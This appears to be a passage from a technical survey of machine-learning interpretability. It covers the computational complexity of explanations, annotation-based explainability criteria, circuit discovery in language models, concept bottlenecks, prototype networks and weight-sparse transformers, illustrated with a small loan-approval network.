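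Perceptrons lose their advantage over multilayer networks here, because people cannot always tell whether an input matters by looking at its weight. Suppose a perceptron has three inputs with weights of 50, 50 and 1, and approves an applicant if the total is at least 100. The third input never changes the decision. If the threshold rises to 101, the third input decides every case in which the other two are present. This is easy to see with three weights, but with hundreds of different weights a computer may have to search an enormous number of combinations to find out whether an input matters. Bassan and colleagues regard this as evidence that linear models lack global interpretability, even though people can easily see what each input contributes to one decision.

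### Questions about the inside of a network

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, apply the same approach to a network's units. A circuit is a subset of the units, and it is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when the other units are removed. Researchers look for small circuits because they hope a few units account for a particular behaviour.

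For the loan applicant with an income of 0.9 and a debt of 0.3, the unit h1 is a sufficient circuit, because on its own it gives a score of 1.2, which is enough for approval. It is not sufficient for the applicant with an income of 0.95 and a debt of 0.65. The full network refuses this loan, but without h2 the score would be 0.6 and the network would approve it. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this difference between local and global circuits helps explain why circuits that seem faithful in experiments can turn out not to be.

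Many versions of the search for sufficient circuits are provably NP-hard or worse. They remain hard when the network's depth is limited, and many are also hard to solve approximately.

Some less ambitious searches are manageable, such as the search for a quasi-minimal circuit, which may contain unnecessary units but includes at least one unit known to be essential to it. Such a circuit exists whenever the whole network shows a behaviour that disappears when all the units are removed. If a researcher removes the units one by one, some removal must be the first to break the behaviour. The units present just before that removal form a sufficient circuit, and the unit removed at that step is essential to it.

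### What worst-case results show about one network

These hardness results describe the most difficult cases in a family as the models get larger. Under the usual complexity assumptions, no method can answer a query quickly for every network, but the query may still be easy for a particular network. If a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can run it on all 1,048,576 combinations. With 100 inputs, this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion combinations a second, but a faster method might still work if the network has a convenient structure.

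The proofs build hard cases by encoding difficult logical or numerical problems in the weights, and trained networks may not resemble these cases. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for research into the features that make models hard to interpret in practice. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis, arguing that researchers know too little about real networks to make safe assumptions about them. They add that the failures of existing circuit-finding methods suggest that real cases are at least this hard. This evidence is indirect, because a method can also fail on an easy problem.

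A polynomial result also does not guarantee that people will understand a model. A computer can quickly find the minimum change for a decision tree with a million tests or a perceptron with a million inputs, although nobody could read either. Barceló and colleagues describe their queries as post-hoc and do not claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability. Low complexity does mean that a computer can produce exact explanations quickly, which is valuable to a refused applicant.

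## Criteria that require every part of a model to be explained

Lipton's decomposability test requires an intuitive explanation for every part of a model, but it provides no way to check those explanations and does not specify whether explaining the parts separately is enough. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, turn the idea into a test that a developer could submit to a regulator. They call a model inherently explainable if somebody can explain all its parts, and all the ways the parts combine, with evidence for each claim.

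### Annotations and coverage

Merry and colleagues define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and some purpose. A model is explainable if it has an accurate representation that the audience can understand and that serves the purpose.

They then draw the model as a graph. Each input, calculation and output is a node, and connections show which nodes pass numbers to which others. A node can apply any function, so the same kind of graph can represent a regression, a decision tree or a neural network.

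An annotation consists of a part of the graph, a hypothesis about what that part does, and evidence for the hypothesis. The hypothesis can be in plain words even when the evidence is technical. For example, a developer might claim that one part of a model creates a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50, and prove it by showing that this part computes a positive multiple of (age − 50)² plus a constant. If the algebra is too hard, the evidence can come from experiments, such as removing the part or replacing it with a simpler equivalent. The audience decides which kinds of evidence to accept. A list of important features can be evidence for a hypothesis, but it is not an explanation on this account because it leaves out what the model does with them.

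Leaf annotations explain the basic parts of a model, and composition annotations explain how those parts combine. The loan network needs three annotations.

| Type | Part of the network | Hypothesis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | From income and debt through h1 | Measures how far income exceeds debt | h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) |
| Leaf | From debt through h2 | Measures how much of the debt lies above 0.5 | h2 = max(0, x2 − 0.5) |
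| Composition | Where h1 and h2 meet in the score | Counts the margin twice and subtracts the excess debt | score = 2·h1 − h2 |

Structural coverage is the share of nodes that the leaf annotations cover. A node counts as covered only if the annotations include every connection leaving it. Merry and colleagues give the example of an input that feeds two hidden units, which both feed one output. An annotation of the route through the first unit covers that unit and the output, but not the second unit. It does not cover the input either, because the input also connects to the second unit. Structural coverage is therefore 50 per cent until someone annotates the other route.

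Compositional coverage requires an annotation for every combination of parts, up to one that spans the whole model from inputs to outputs. Merry and colleagues point out that a person could know that one part of a model computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure without knowing whether the model adds or multiplies the two.

A model is explainable if a complete set of valid annotations exists, and explained once someone has produced that set. The loan network is both, so it passes this test. Neither of the 2018 taxonomies includes a test of this kind.

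### Regressions and trees

A linear regression with five features is easy to annotate. Each feature gets a leaf annotation stating how much a one-unit increase adds to the output, with the coefficient as evidence. A single composition annotation states that the five contributions are summed.

Every part of a regression with 10,000 features can also be explained this way, but explaining how the parts combine is harder. "All 10,000 contributions add up" is true, but Merry and colleagues consider it empty because it would not help most audiences see which features matter or why the model made a prediction. A developer might do better to group the features into categories such as demographics, laboratory results and medications, and explain each group before combining them. If software generated the features automatically, there may be no meaningful groups.

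Merry and colleagues attribute the large regression's failure to the difference between structural and compositional coverage. However, the sentence about 10,000 contributions has the same form as the sentence about five, and they accept that it is formally valid. The large regression fails only the requirement that an audience understand the explanation. The graph shows a developer which things need explaining, but people still have to judge whether each explanation is good.

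Merry and colleagues are more lenient with decision trees. They annotate each path from the root to a leaf as an if-then rule, and the composition annotation states that exactly one path applies to any input. A tree with 20 tests on every path has about a million paths, and it would meet these conditions just as well as a tree with four paths. If saying "they all add up" explains nothing about 10,000 features, saying "exactly one applies" should explain nothing about a million rules. Merry and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may struggle to form a hypothesis about a particular path, but they don't ask whether an audience could understand the tree as a whole.

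### The dense network

Merry and colleagues give an example of a model that fails, a network with 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units each and 1 output, for a total of 37 nodes and 336 connections. A person could calculate one output by hand in about 12 minutes at one operation a second, so the network would meet a one-hour limit on simulatability. But every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and nothing in the layout shows where one meaningful part ends and another begins. Any subset of the connections is a candidate part, and there are 2^336 subsets, or about 1.4 × 10^101. Merry and colleagues conclude that nobody could find the meaningful ones even if there are any.

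The number of subsets does not establish this. The regression with 10,000 features has 2^10,000 subsets of connections, yet its basic parts are obvious. The difficulty of a search depends on what guides it. Merry and colleagues argue that missing connections guide the search in a sparse network, and researchers have since applied this idea to language models by training them with mostly zero weights. The weights of a dense network can also guide the search, because some connections affect the output far more than others. Removing each connection in turn to measure its effect would take only 336 tests. These tests would not always reveal the best division into parts. Adolfi and colleagues' hardness results make it unlikely that any fast method always could, though less ambitious searches can be feasible.

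A developer could cover the whole network without searching, by annotating each of its 33 hidden and output units separately. A typical hypothesis would be "multiplies its inputs by these weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero". Every annotation would be exact, but together they would amount to the printout that Gilpin and colleagues describe, and nobody would learn anything from it. So the audience clause excludes the dense network, as it excludes the large regression.

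Merry and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion than their criterion allows. They describe the criterion as sufficient but explicitly not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable. Yet their formal definition of inherent explainability uses "iff" (if and only if), which would make the criterion necessary, and they conclude that dense networks are not inherently explainable because there is no tractable way to decompose them. Even the stricter definition requires only that a full explanation exist, and whether one exists does not depend on how long it would take to find.

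### A complete explanation of a heart-risk model

Merry and colleagues apply the criterion in full to PREDICT, which about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers fitted it to the records of 401,752 patients. PREDICT is a Cox proportional hazards model, which adds up weighted features and uses the total to scale the hazard (the rate at which people have heart attacks, strokes and similar events). It has 12 predictors, 3 interaction terms that let one predictor change the effect of another, and separate weights for women and men.

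For example, a man of European descent with average age, blood pressure and cholesterol ratio, middling deprivation and no other risk factors has a five-year risk of 2.5 per cent. Current smoking multiplies the hazard by 1.66, raising his risk to 4.1 per cent. Also having diabetes multiplies the hazard by another 1.75, raising his risk to 7.1 per cent.

The explanation has 12 leaf annotations, one for each predictor. In the annotation for age, the claim is that each additional year raises the risk by 7 to 8 per cent, and the evidence is the model's coefficients, which give 7.8 per cent for women and 7.0 per cent for men. Four composition annotations group the predictors into demographics, biomarkers, behaviour and other conditions, and treatments. One global annotation describes how to add the four groups together and convert the total into a risk.

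An AI tool wrote the first draft in about 15 minutes, and Merry and colleagues spent about two hours refining it before a closer review. They also regard the paper's readers as verifiers and count their acceptance as evidence that the framework works. However, the annotations contain mistakes. According to one, former smokers have a 15 to 25 per cent higher risk than people who never smoked, but the coefficients given as evidence imply 8 to 9 per cent. The evidence for the demographics group lists all the group's coefficients as statistically significant, but according to the annotation for family history, its coefficient is not significant for women.

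The composition also contains a more serious mistake. All three interaction terms link predictors in different groups, so the groups add up correctly only if each term belongs to just one of them. Merry and colleagues put the interaction between blood pressure and blood-pressure medication in the annotations for both predictors, so adding up the groups counts it twice. For a man on medication whose systolic pressure is 30 points above average, this makes the hazard 15 per cent lower than the one PREDICT calculates.

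These mistakes are easy to correct, and PREDICT is still a good candidate for an explainable model. But the criterion requires every annotation to be valid, so in Merry and colleagues' terms PREDICT is explainable but not yet explained. The mistakes were easy to find because the format puts each claim next to its evidence. A formal consistency check should also have caught the double counting. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that requires the interpretation of a model's parts to agree with the behaviour of the whole model.

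Some of the annotations also make claims about the world outside the model. PREDICT assigns a higher risk to people who take blood-pressure medication, and Merry and colleagues explain that doctors prescribe it to people who are already at risk. This explanation is probably right, but the coefficient would look the same if the medication were harmful. By their own rule, the evidence for an annotation concerns only how the model behaves, not whether it is right about the world.

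### How much of a trained network researchers can explain

PREDICT has a few dozen coefficients, and the meaning of each predictor is known before anyone inspects the model, but the hidden units of an ordinary trained network have no such labels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what a network's internal parts compute and try to label them. Their results are a good test of how much of an ordinary network people could annotate.

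The first obstacle is that single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a replacement for many of the model's calculations, built from features, which are units that are each active on few inputs and often stand for something people can name. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph that shows how the active features influence each other and the next word, and that includes "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

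*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the output changed to "Sacramento". In Merry and colleagues' terms, the label "Texas" is a leaf hypothesis, the sequence of steps that produces "Austin" is a composition hypothesis, and the experiment is evidence for both.

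However, Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the replacement works in a smaller, 18-layer language model. With ten million features, the replacement predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original on half of a sample of prompts. They had restricted the sample to prompts where the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best replacement had an error of about 22 per cent in reconstructing the calculations it replaced.

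Full graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers also prune them. In a 236-node graph for one prompt about an acronym, 87 per cent of the influence on the most important nodes came from features or prompt words instead of errors. In a 27-node graph for the same prompt, the figure was 58 per cent. The drop illustrates the trade-off that Gilpin and colleagues describe between interpretability and completeness.

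The graphs don't show how a language model calculates its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The method takes these patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows that B was marked as the correct option but not how the model worked this out. A graph may also misrepresent the route to an answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the same kind of replacement on a small artificial model whose workings are known. The replacement could turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. The Dallas graph contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas, and it is unclear from the graph alone whether the original model has that shortcut.

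#### Splitting up a whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide up a model's own weights, which avoids a replacement with a different structure. They split each weight matrix of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces that add up to the original, apart from a remainder that they trained to matter as little as possible. The method looks for a split in which most pieces are unnecessary on any one input. It found about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them for each word or word fragment.

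The researchers then ran the model with different pieces switched on. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The last column gives the share of its total training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What is switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
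| The important pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the important pieces | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8 to 12% |

The loss rises by 8 to 11 per cent when the model has to rely on the important pieces. Language models improve very slowly late in training, so even this small rise is equivalent to losing about 90 per cent of the training. By the same measure, an earlier method that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with 16 million features kept the equivalent of 10 per cent of the training. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes both models were trained about equally efficiently.

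Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether the supposedly unimportant pieces are unimportant by searching for the combination of removals that would do the most damage. The model's predictions held up fairly well against a 20-step search but collapsed after 160 steps. The researchers do not think a good decomposition has to withstand every such attack, but the result means it is not yet safe to claim that every combination of pieces judged unimportant on a given input can be removed without effect.

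In Merry and colleagues' terms, this is close to a complete list of parts for a small language model, but far from a complete explanation. The software that labelled the parts failed to identify that some respond to a word's position in the text instead of its meaning. The researchers traced how parts combine only for selected behaviours, such as closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her". They understood the parts well enough to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts emotions. Kimi K3 has about 42,000 times as many parameters as this model.

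Merry and colleagues advise caution in summarizing such results as a percentage of the network explained, because nobody knows in advance which percentage matters most. Coverage may get easier as it grows, since models reuse their parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that related tasks, such as continuing different kinds of sequence, rely on shared parts in both GPT-2 Small and the larger Llama-2-7B.

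### What removing a part can prove

Most evidence about a network's parts comes from removing or changing them, a method Merry and colleagues accept for verifying an annotation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how such evidence can mislead. In a small language model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions.

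When Yavuz replaced these neurons' values with those from questions about other countries, almost nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question was, so they could hardly determine which city the model chose. The model needed their signal, but the experiment didn't link it to the content of the question, so it doesn't support the natural annotation that these neurons store facts about capitals.

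Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe the same problem in neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to that region the bird recovers. The immediate effect arises partly because silencing the region disturbs others. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state which operation they think a part performs and predict which other quantities should and should not change when they alter it. The swap from Texas to California is a test of this kind, because the hypothesis predicts a specific new answer. Removing the Texas features would have given weaker evidence.

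### Several explanations of the same behaviour

More fundamentally, different explanations can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on simple logical functions so that they could check the possible explanations exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to match each circuit's units to logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that fitted the units' activity, and found an average of about 536 valid interpretations per circuit.

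When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks at once, so these toy results may overstate how many interpretations a language model has.

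Researchers have found this in real language models too. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a standard task in which GPT-2 reads a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to prefer "Mary" to "John". They found one circuit that did this perfectly, then searched for another while penalising any overlap with the first. The second circuit was also perfect. Each used about 4 per cent of the model's connections, and they shared only 96 connections out of 2,351.

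These circuits work with everything else in the model set to zero, which never happens in normal use, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-2 ordinarily runs both as separate procedures. Both do seem to matter, though, because removing either one from the full model cuts accuracy to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, even though the other circuit is nearly intact. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should present a circuit as one valid way the model can perform a task, not as the mechanism behind it.

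Yavuz reached a similar result for small groups of neurons. The work built on a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz built comparable groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models, for questions that take two steps to answer, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 28 of 32 cases, changing the whole group made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the final one. The smallest subset that had this effect ranged from one neuron to eight. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each had this effect on their own.

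The usual search procedure can hide such variety. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers typically average over many examples of a task and report a single circuit, without checking whether the model handles all the examples the same way.

Merry and colleagues' criterion requires only one valid explanation, so a network with several can pass. They want different explanations for different audiences. A doctor and a statistician can use different descriptions of PREDICT because both descriptions are true of the same formula. Méloux and colleagues' explanations, however, conflict over which algorithm the network runs or where in the network it runs. When two such explanations both pass the tests, the tests are too weak to show which is right.

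How much it matters whether an explanation is unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be good enough if it lets people predict or control a network, even if it is not the only one. An engineer who wants to correct a behaviour may need just one circuit that reproduces it. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending network uses postcodes needs more, because a circuit that reproduces the network's decisions without postcodes does not show that the network ignores them. Gauderis and colleagues would choose between explanations by weighing accuracy against complexity, but in Méloux and colleagues' experiments simplicity could not single out one explanation.

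### Whether explanations of parts are intrinsic

Researchers do this work on networks that are already trained, so its timing makes it post hoc, and Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) classify it that way in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. But they define intrinsic methods by a causal test, which requires the parts that people interpret to be in the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. Yavuz's neurons pass this test, and so, arguably, do Bushnaq and colleagues' pieces, which add up to nearly all of the model's own weights. The case is weaker for the features in an attribution graph, because they belong to a second network that imitates the first.

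None of these networks is intrinsically interpretable, because people can understand them only through later analysis. The explanations differ from a surrogate such as LIME because they describe the network's own parts, and an experiment on the network can refute them.

Merry and colleagues' criterion doesn't restrict when or how an explanation is produced. If researchers completely annotated a dense network after ten years of work, the network would count as having been inherently explainable from the start. "Inherently explainable" is therefore a broader category than "intrinsically interpretable". The boundary between the two is a matter of degree, since even PREDICT took more than two hours to annotate. Most of that work was reading coefficients whose meaning was already clear, whereas researchers studying an ordinary network first have to find out what its parts are.

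## Networks designed to be interpretable

A developer can build a network whose parts have known meanings, or at least few connections, to try to avoid having to work out what the parts do. Such a design is intrinsic under the causal test in Gao and colleagues' April 2026 survey if the parts people interpret are on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the output.

This test excludes surrogates, because editing the weighted sum that LIME fitted to a network does not change the network. It also excludes written explanations that a system generates after making a decision. But almost every hidden unit of an ordinary network passes, including units that nobody can describe. The test therefore depends on a separate judgement that the parts are interpretable, and according to the survey, researchers have no accepted definition or measure of interpretability. They mostly use stand-ins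 such as sparsity, but a unit in a sparse network can still respond to several unrelated things.

### Side channels

The criterion also sets no minimum for how much of the output the interpretable parts must determine. Some designs include a side channel, which lets information reach the output without passing through those parts. The survey counts these designs as intrinsic, and says they give up some of the match between structure and explanation to gain capability.

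Suppose a lender adds a side channel, z, to the loan network:

score = 2·h1 − h2 + z

A large, unreadable network computes z from the applicant's whole file. Changing h1 still changes the score, so h1 still passes the test. But the two readable terms together always lie between −0.5 and 2, so an applicant with z above 1 always gets the loan, and one with z below −1.5 never does. If z is spread evenly between −10 and 10, income and debt can affect the decision for only one applicant in eight.

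As worded, the criterion allows side channels. The survey's name for it, "causal necessity", suggests a stricter test, in which the network could not have reached its output without the interpretable parts. Most of this lender's decisions would fail that test. A developer who uses a side channel should at least report how much of the output comes through it.

### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining neural networks (2018) keep the weighted sum of a linear model but let the weights vary with the input:

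f(x) = Σ θ_i(x)·h_i(x)

Each h_i(x) is a concept, which can be one of the inputs or a feature the network has learned. Each θ_i(x) is the weight of that concept for this input. The network returns its prediction together with the concepts and their weights, which serve as the explanation.

Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements for these explanations. Explicitness means that people can understand them immediately. Faithfulness means that the weights show how much each concept really matters. Stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations.

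The loan network can be written in this form with income, debt and the constant 1 as its concepts. Their weights are 2, −2 and 0 for the approved applicant and 2, −3 and 0.5 for the refused one, the same weights that LIME would recover. Among applicants whose income exceeds their debt, the weights change only where debt passes 0.5.

The form alone guarantees very little, because any black box could be presented this way. A developer could get the same scores by giving debt a weight of zero and setting the weight of income to the score divided by income. The refused applicant's score of 0.45 would then be 0.47 times an income of 0.95, and the explanation would be that debt played no part in the refusal.

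The stability requirement is meant to prevent this. Suppose the refused applicant cut their debt from 0.65 to 0.63, which would raise the score to 0.51. The weight of income in the misleading version would jump from 0.47 to 0.54 although income had not changed, whereas the honest weights would stay the same.

Since the weights can be any function of the input, the form itself does not reduce accuracy. Any loss comes from forcing the weights to be stable or from using too few concepts. The survey lists reduced expressive power and less efficient training as the usual drawbacks of this family of designs, but gives no figures for self-explaining networks.

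A self-explaining network usually computes its weights with an ordinary deep network, so people can see that debt has a weight of −3 but not why. If the concepts are inputs, whoever chose the data determined their meaning before training. If the network learns its own concepts, somebody has to work out their meaning after training, for example by looking at the cases that activate each one most.

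Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (2025) make more of the calculation visible, because every connection applies a learned curve to a single number and people can plot each curve. But in the basic form, a network with n inputs has (2n + 1)(n + 1) curves, which is 15 for two inputs and 20,301 for a hundred. The survey also cites evidence that these networks are slow and unstable to train, and perform worse than standard networks as they grow.

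### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models (Koh et al., 2020) use concepts that people define before training. The first part of the model scores an input on a fixed list of concepts, and the second part predicts the label from those scores alone. Developers need training examples marked with the correct concepts as well as the correct label.

Suppose the first part of a lender's network reads an applicant's bank records and scores three concepts from 0 to 1. The second part multiplies each score by a weight and approves the loan if the total is above 0.5.

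| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Savings | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Recent default | 0.7 | −3 | −2.1 |

The total is −0.1, so the network rejects the application. A loan officer then finds that the default belongs to another customer with the same name, and sets the default's score to 0. The total rises to 2.0 and the applicant gets the loan. The officer doesn't need to retrain the network or know how it processes bank records.

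However, the officer can read only the step from concepts to decision. The first part of the model is an ordinary network, so the officer can't see why it gave "recent default" a score of 0.7.

According to the survey, concept bottlenecks also often lose accuracy because the list of concepts is incomplete. If repayment depends on something that isn't on the list, such as irregular spending, the second part never receives it. One remedy is to represent each concept by many numbers instead of one, which preserves more detail but makes the concept harder to read. Another is to add a side channel for information the concepts leave out. In CB-LLM, a version for language models, developers train the side channel to contain as little information about the listed concepts as possible, so that the model has to get that information from the concepts themselves.

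#### Leakage

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. This can happen when developers train both parts of the model together, because the training adjusts the scores to improve the final prediction as well as to match the concept labels.

For example, the lender's network might learn to give applicants without a default a score of 0.1 if they live in one district and 0.3 if they live in another. Both scores are close enough to 0 to look like "no default", but the weight of −3 turns the difference between them into 0.6 points. Two applicants who both score 0.5 for steady income and 0.3 for savings would get totals of 1.0 and 0.4, and the lender would refuse the second because of where they live.

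The leaking score passes the path-to-output test. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe leakage as a failure of meaning, not of causation. In their example, a concept named "sports" also encodes gender. The number given for its contribution to the output is correct, but its name only partly describes what contributed.

Koh and colleagues' remedy is to train the second part separately on the true concept labels. These are 0 or 1, so the second part never learns to use small differences between scores. The lender could also round the scores, so that the second part would treat both applicants in the example the same. Either remedy may lower accuracy, because the leaked information may have helped predict repayment. A concept bottleneck that matches an ordinary network's accuracy may therefore do so partly by leaking, and developers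 should test for leakage before concluding that the concepts were sufficient.

### Prototypes and sparse features

Labelling concepts takes a lot of work, so other designs learn interpretable components without such labels. Prototype networks classify an image by how closely its parts resemble typical image parts learned during training. Their explanations have the form "this looks like that", such as a match between a bird's wing and a wing in a training photograph.

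The weakness of prototype networks is their measure of similarity, which they learn along with the prototypes. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann et al., 2026) cites two studies as evidence that people typically cannot predict what a prototype network will rate as similar. It also cites Baniecki and Biecek, who showed that these networks can learn arbitrary measures of similarity and even represent birds using only prototypes of cars. The network does use such prototypes to compute its output, and the final step is readable, but "this wing looks like that headlight" explains nothing to a person. The prototypes are learned in training, and people interpret them afterwards by guessing what the two pictures have in common.

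Sparse-feature classifiers limit how many features each category can use. Norrenbrock and colleagues introduced one such classifier, the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), in 2025. In QPM, each category typically has at most five features, and its score is their unweighted sum. The developers first train an ordinary network with a penalty that encourages its features to differ. An optimisation procedure then selects a small set of features and assigns them to categories. The developers then train the network further with those assignments fixed, so that each feature adapts to the categories that share it.

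Anyone can list the five features that a QPM uses for a category and compare categories that share some of them. But training does not specify what each feature should mean. Norrenbrock and colleagues trained a QPM with 50 features on 396 kinds of birds and cars. With five features per category, each feature served about 40 categories on average, and many served both birds and cars.

#### Splitting the features after training

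MonoQPM, published in November 2026, splits such features into separate concepts. Norrenbrock and colleagues freeze a trained QPM and, for each feature, collect the correctly classified training images from the categories that use it. They record how much of each internal channel is active for each image, compress each image's record to one number, and look for clusters. Each cluster becomes a concept. One feature, for example, splits into a concept for white seabirds and another for sparrows. On the mixed set of birds and cars, the method separated the two completely in all three network types for which they report this test.

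The table shows the average loss of models based on ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of ResNet. A lower loss means that the model gives the right category a higher probability.

| Images | Ordinary network | QPM | MonoQPM | Concepts per QPM feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kinds of bird | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.6 |
| 196 kinds of car | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| Birds and cars together | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 2.6 |
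| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 0.96 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 4.9 |

Restricting the features worsens the model's predictions. On ImageNet, the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the right category falls from 38 per cent in the ordinary network to 26 per cent in the QPM. Splitting the features, as MonoQPM does, leaves the model's top prediction unchanged by design.

The split does improve the model's list of alternatives. Norrenbrock and colleagues had each model return a set of categories large enough to include the right one at a guaranteed rate. At a rate of 88 per cent on ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets were 66 per cent as large as the QPM's. On a measure of how many wrong categories remain plausible, MonoQPM did slightly better than the ordinary network on birds and cars, but about three times worse on ImageNet.

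The concepts are less closely connected to the decision than the features are. MonoQPM determines which of a feature's concepts is present from the scores that the original QPM has already calculated. If "gull" has the highest score among the categories that use the feature, the seabird concept is marked as present and the feature no longer adds to the sparrows' scores. The seabird concept therefore changes the scores of other categories, but it can't be the reason that the model chose "gull". Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that a later version could identify the concept from the network's internal activity instead.

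They also say that inherently interpretable designs frequently need further post-hoc analysis, and MonoQPM is an example. The short list of features is part of the design, but the concepts come from clustering after training, and people have to interpret the clusters from sample images. This can be hard even when the clusters separate cleanly. Norrenbrock and colleagues show a feature that might respond to the eyes of all its birds or to different properties of two groups, and say that people can't tell which by looking at the images.

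### Weight-sparse transformers

The designs so far make the last step of a network readable but leave most of the earlier calculation opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify every step by training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with nearly all the weights set to zero.

The models learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units or mix several concepts together.

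The OpenAI group measured the effect with 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other unit at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The full model also needed the circuit's units, since removing only those severely damaged its performance on the task.

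#### Reading a circuit

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two numbers for each word or symbol. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention layer uses the first number to find the opening mark, then copies the second number to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

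A second circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 symbols only 0.02. When they tested the full model on long nested lists, it did close them with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

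This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the explanation predicted an error that the researchers had not yet seen. It also meets Hu and colleagues' requirement that a claim about a part should predict something specific.

#### Who interprets the circuits

Nobody gives the units a meaning before or during training. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about one person-day on each, removing unnecessary units and testing their descriptions of the circuit. Sparse training made this work much easier, but the circuits still had to be interpreted after training.

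The circuits are also harder to isolate than their size suggests. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. For more complex tasks, they found that concepts were still partly spread over several units that also had other functions.

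*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. It adds that zeros are trivially interpretable, so a large fraction of all the weights can be explained. The result for non-zero weights is more informative, because if 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, 99.9 per cent of the weights count as interpretable even if none of the non-zero ones has been explained.

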